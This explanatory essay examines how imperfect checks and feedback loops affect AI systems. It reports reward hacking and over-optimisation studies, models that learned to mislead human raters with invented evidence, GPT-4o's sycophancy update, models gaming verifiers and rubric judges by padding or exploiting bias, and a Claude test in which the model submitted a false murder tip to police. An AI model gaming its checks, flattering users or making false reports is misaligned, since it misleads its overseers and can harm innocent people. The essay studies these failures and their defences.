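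A model judge often didn't favour the improved answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro compare revisions made with and without feedback, using only the planted errors that Gemini 3 Flash needed feedback to fix. It preferred the corrected revision only 54.6% of the time. Yet when a judge compared o3's original answers with the faulty versions, which differed only in the planted error, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. Revisions differ in many other ways, including style, which can obscure the error. A company that uses such a judge to evaluate its users' corrections may wrongly conclude that they aren't useful.

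Users notice only some errors, though. They can easily see that a program crashes or that a memo has the wrong client's name. They are much less likely to notice that it cites a repealed statute, since many people ask for a memo because they don't know the law. Someone who reads the footbridge notice has no reason to suspect that it should mention a limit of ten people. Users who notice an error may fix it themselves or stop using the product, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that an answer was right.

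Complaints can't replace a random audit, because clients report some errors far more often than others. Suppose 50 memos in 1,000 have the wrong client's name and another 50 cite a repealed statute. Clients report 40 of the wrong names and one of the repealed statutes. If the company fixes the names, complaints fall by 98%, but the more harmful half of the faulty memos remains.

Some complaints aren't about errors. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort the real feedback, it classified only 47.9% as applying to everyone who asked the same question. The rest was more personal, such as a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe from a user who hadn't asked for one at first.

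### A false tip to the police

Sometimes an AI system's output goes to someone who didn't request it and doesn't know its source. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model invented and carried out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched "the description" near the scene, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

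On 28 September, Anthropic discovered that Claude had submitted a false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia homicide 72 days earlier. It told the police on 7 October, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The police had not known about the tip, as Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*. When they looked, they found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and had never reached investigators.

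One check had therefore worked, but nobody who could change the model's behaviour learned the result. The website's records contained the spam label, but the police didn't know that an AI model had sent the tip, and Anthropic didn't know about the label. Even confirmation that the form had gone through wouldn't have shown that the tip was false.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that the cases identified so far had minimal real-world impact. That seems fair for this tip, but largely because of the spam filter. A tip that reached a detective could have wasted days or directed suspicion at an innocent person, and a correction 81 days later would not have undone that. For actions like this, a check has to come before submission. After finding the tip, Anthropic ended the test and added a validation step for future tests, according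 to police statements in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*.

A random audit would probably not have found the tip sooner. If the tip was the only false submission among 10,000 test tasks, a review of 500 random tasks would have had a 5% chance of including it. Searching the test's logs for every form the model submitted would have been much more effective, but somebody would first have had to recognise forms as a risk. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms.

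## What happens when a system is optimised against its check

A company that uses a check to catch bad memos from its model will also want to use it to get better ones. It can generate twenty drafts and send the one with the highest score, or it can train the model on the scores. Both methods optimise against the check. A check that is accurate on ordinary outputs may be much less accurate on outputs produced by selecting or training for high scores.

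### A thermometer that reads too high

Suppose the thermometer in the heated room reads b degrees too high. The controller receives y + b instead of y, so it sets

u = r + K(r − y − b)

Since y = u + d, collecting the terms in y gives

y = r + (d − Kb)/(1 + K)

As the gain K rises, the draught's effect shrinks towards zero, but the error from the thermometer's bias grows towards b. With r = 20, d = −5, b = 2 and K = 99, the room settles at 17.97 degrees while the display shows 19.97. Without feedback the room would settle at 15 degrees, so a biased sensor is better than none if the draught is larger than the bias. With no draught, however, the heater would hold the room at 20 degrees without feedback, and adding the loop would cool it to about 18.

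The thermometer's bias is 2 degrees whatever the heater does. A judge's bias depends on the text, so a model can learn to write the kind of text that the judge overrates. The equivalent in the room would be a heater that blows hot air at the thermometer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as

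score = true quality + bias + noise

Training goes wrong when it raises the bias term while true quality stalls or falls.

### Selection by an imperfect check

Suppose 1% of a model's candidate answers are correct, and a check passes 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 candidates, 10 are correct, and 9 of these pass. The other 990 are wrong, and 99 of these pass. Only 9 of the 108 answers that pass (about 8%) are correct, although the check is right 90% of the time.

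Generating more candidates doesn't change this share. A check that passed every correct answer would raise it only to 9%, but one that passed 1% of wrong answers instead of 10% would raise it to 48%. When most candidates are wrong, the check's most important property is how rarely it accepts a wrong one. Checking a proposed factorisation by multiplying the two factors never accepts a wrong answer, so it works even with a model that is right 1% of the time.

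Choosing the draft with the highest score has a similar effect. If true quality and the judge's random noise both follow normal distributions with the same variance, only half of a draft's lead over the average is real, so a draft that scores 30 points above average will typically be 15 points better. That draft is still better than average, so this kind of noise alone can't explain why true quality sometimes falls as scores rise.

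### Goodhart's law and over-optimisation

Goodhart's law is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In AI training, the measure is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality people want. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which further increases in the proxy lower true quality. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns more reward while true quality falls.

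An early careful measurement came from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They worked with reward models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in bulk, so a large reward model stood in for the human raters and defined true quality. Smaller reward models learned from its verdicts, and the researchers then optimised answers against the smaller ones. As they did so, true quality first rose and then fell. When they picked the best of n answers, the gain in true quality followed

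R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, choosing the top scorer from about 150 answers would give the largest gain, and choosing it from 24 million would be no better than taking the first answer. Over-optimisation was less severe with reward models that were larger or trained on more data.

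Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training examples. If longer answers were always better in those examples, the model may always score longer answers higher, and selection will then favour answers far too long to be useful.

### Training on human approval

Human judgement can also be a flawed check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models with rewards designed to imitate human approval. People then had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a program. Training raised the human approval rate by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the story task, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs. After training,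 the models gave more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence for wrong answers.

The story results now look much weaker. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts) reports that the training software cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text, and that the reward model never saw the story. After the critics fixed these faults and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% with no reward hacking. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. When they put the faults back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and the hacking did not return, so the original result may also have depended on the older model.

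*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* includes a reply from the original researchers, who say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to read a long document. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about well-run training, but it is relevant to legal memos, because someone who judges a memo without having read the cited cases can reward only how convincing it sounds.

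In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans, and began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company initially thought that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The update had done well in trials with a small number of users, but those trials also counted thumbs-up ratings, so they partly repeated a measure used in training.

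### Training on verifiable rewards

With verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer and its verdict is the reward. The model writes several answers to a question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The program can still accept an answer that doesn't do what the question asked. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to work out a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east", from examples. GPT-5 and Olmo 3, which had trained on verifiable rewards, sometimes listed the right label for each train instead of stating a rule, and the checking program accepted this. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which had not trained this way, did not do this.

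It is usually impossible to say how much quality such shortcuts cost, because nobody can measure true quality for every answer. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, found a task where a program can. A small model had to explain why a security policy allowed or blocked an action. The policy covers only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can work out exactly which features of a situation settled the decision. The researchers trained the model for 150 steps against various faulty checks and used the exact one to measure the result. The model's explanations scored 0.731 out of 1 before training. Two figures in a row are from two runs:

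| What the training check rewarded | True quality after training |
|---|---|
| Citing exactly the features that matter | 0.838, 0.905 |
| The same, with a language model reading the explanation | 0.865 |
| The same, with each feature misread 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| The same, with each feature misread 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Only the right decision | 0.714 |
| Citing enough features to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

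The check in the last row has no penalty for irrelevant features, so the model learned to pad its answers with them. In one case it cited eight features when three settled the decision. In the first of the two runs, the check's score reached 0.940 while true quality fell to 0.667. A council could get the same result if it trained a model to write footbridge notices and scored them against a list of required facts. The model could copy out the inspector's whole record, which would include the limit of ten people, but few walkers would read far enough to find it.

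Rewarding only the decision failed for a different reason. The model already made the right decision nearly every time, so all its answers scored the same and it learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps.

Before training, the researchers measured how often each check preferred the worse of two explanations. The check that rewarded only the decision preferred the worse one 50.4% of the time, about what chance would give, and the check that allowed padding did so 20.8% of the time. At the same rate of wrong preferences, checks that scored explanations too high did more harm than checks that scored them too low. The size of the harm is uncertain. The harm from the check that allowed padding, measured against training on the exact check, was 0.218 in the original experiment but only 0.017 to 0.096 in ten replications.

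Researchers also disagree about how accurate a check needs to be. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts, one in which training tolerates a check's errors and one in which it amplifies them. The type of error probably explains much of the difference. If a check accepts wrong answers at a rate ρ⁺ and rejects right ones at a rate ρ⁻, *Checking the Checkers* (2026) shows that the training signal shrinks by a factor of

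J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

With both error rates at 30%, the signal is 40% as strong but still favours right answers. In programming experiments with random errors, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a peak test score of 0.892 with both rates at 5%, 0.869 at 30% and 0.781 at 50%, where the verdict carries no information. Raising the rates from 5% to 30% lowered the score by only about a fifth as much as raising them from 5% to 50%.

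A model optimised against a check can learn to trigger the check's systematic errors, but not its random ones. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that systematic errors can slow learning, stop it early or make performance collapse, and that the overall error rate doesn't predict which will happen. Random errors still add up when a check has many parts. In the security task, misreading each of ten features 15% of the time leaves at least one misreading in 80% of explanations, which may be why that check did so much harm.

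### Training on rubrics and model judges

For open-ended work, the reward usually comes from a model that applies a rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). At regular intervals, a panel of three frontier models applied the same rubrics to the same answers. The researchers looked at criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met, and counted those that all three panel members rejected:

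| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39% at first, 65% at the end | 63% at first, 75% at the end |
| Strong | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

The judges' most common mistake was to accept an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end of training.

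A stronger judge can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. After a model was trained on medical questions with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, the panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

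Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something and only 8.6% rewarded them for avoiding faults. A rubric writer can easily list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it could be wrong or bloated. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, and the panel's members may share a dislike of long answers.

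Wang, Hao and colleagues planted a known bias in a judge by adding a bonus to its score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as praise for itself. In six of eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. The model tended to exploit a bias sooner when good answers already had the favoured feature. In the two runs without exploitation, the model probably hadn't yet come across the feature because it was so rare, which means that a biased judge can look safe if training is short.

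### Defences

Developers can keep one check out of training and watch for its score to diverge from the training score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 steps, with a stronger judge from a different model family. A judge that is always too generous by the same amount doesn't make the gap between the scores grow, so a widening gap is the sign of hacking. With Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge, the training score rose almost to the end, but the panel's scores peaked around the middle of training. This defence fails if both judges share a bias. It also becomes less reliable with use, because a developer who uses the second judge to choose among many versions of a model is optimising against that judge too.

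A wrong answer should be less likely to pass several different checks than one. Of the 1,000 candidates above, 9 correct and 99 wrong answers passed the first check. A second check with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes would leave about 8 correct and 10 wrong, and a third would leave 7 correct and 1 wrong. Using different models as judges may not make their mistakes unrelated, since the weak and strong judges in the rubric experiment made the same types of mistake in almost the same proportions. Combining a rubric with a comparison that doesn't use one is more promising, because the two methods produced opposite verdicts on the trained model.

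How the scores are combined also matters. In the experiment with planted biases, the reward was the sum of an ordinary judge's score and the bonus, so a model could write worse answers and still gain overall. OpenAI's extra reward for thumbs-up ratings may have had a similar effect. Requiring an answer to pass every check separately would prevent this, but would not stop an answer that wrongly passes them all. Extra checks also cost more to run. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) notes this about adding a second model to judge whether an answer meets the request's intent.

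Rewards for abstaining discourage guessing only if the check recognises wrong answers. Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, a model does best to answer when its chance of being right, p, exceeds a threshold t. Suppose the check accepts every right answer and a share f of wrong ones. The chance of acceptance is then p + (1 − p)f, and answering pays whenever

p > (t − f)/(1 − f)

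With t at 75% and a perfect check, the model should answer when it is more than 75% sure. If the check accepts half of wrong answers, the threshold falls to 50%. If it accepts three-quarters or more, the model should always guess. A model that gets better at convincing its judge therefore has less reason to say "I don't know". This follows from the arithmetic of the rule, but experiments are needed to show how strongly real models respond.

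Fresh human audits add information that training doesn't contain. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even a complete record of training gives no advantage in detecting wrong answers that the check accepted. The record contains the same verdict for these answers as for right ones. In simple simulated tasks, a correction based on audits of some of the answers reduced hacking and made more answers correct. Gao and colleagues projected, but did not test, that collecting new human judgements and retraining the reward model k times would add βd ln k to the final quality, for the same total distance d. By this formula, four rounds would add twice as much as two.

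An audit also needs auditors who can see the relevant facts, and a company that acts on their findings. Before the GPT-4o update, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the measured results were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

### The objection to closing the loop

Some people object to giving AI systems feedback at all, because a system with feedback can adjust its behaviour to bring about a result, which a model that only predicts text can't do. A system without feedback also needs a person to improve it, so that person has a chance to notice if it is heading for the wrong goal.

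*Predictive Minds* develops this concern using active inference, a theory from cognitive science and neuroscience in which an organism can reduce its prediction errors by changing its predictions or by changing the world to match them. Language models lack a tight loop between acting and observing the effects, but the paper argues that they may soon have one, and that models might then act to make the world fit their predictions. Suppose a model forecasts that a small bank will fail. Customers read the forecast and withdraw their money, which causes the bank to fail. The forecast gets an excellent Brier score, and training on such scores would reward the model for self-fulfilling predictions.

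One reply is that people already complete the feedback loop between a model and the world. In AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit says that people post models' outputs online and act on them, so the outputs already change the world. Those changes also feed back into the model's learning, but slowly. In the GPT-4o update, for example, users' ratings of earlier answers shaped the new model, which then produced answers for users to rate.

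This reply shows that keeping a widely used model fully open-loop is unrealistic, but it doesn't show that a faster loop is just as safe. OpenAI withdrew its update within days because people were watching how the model behaved. A system that retrained itself every hour could have shifted much further in the same direction before anyone noticed.

People can also choose where the feedback goes. If a check finds that a footbridge notice leaves out the limit of ten people, the council's software can send the notice to an officer, who corrects it. The model doesn't learn from the result, so it can't learn to get past the check. But if the software keeps generating notices until one passes, it is again optimising against the check, and a notice that the check wrongly accepts could end up on the bridge.
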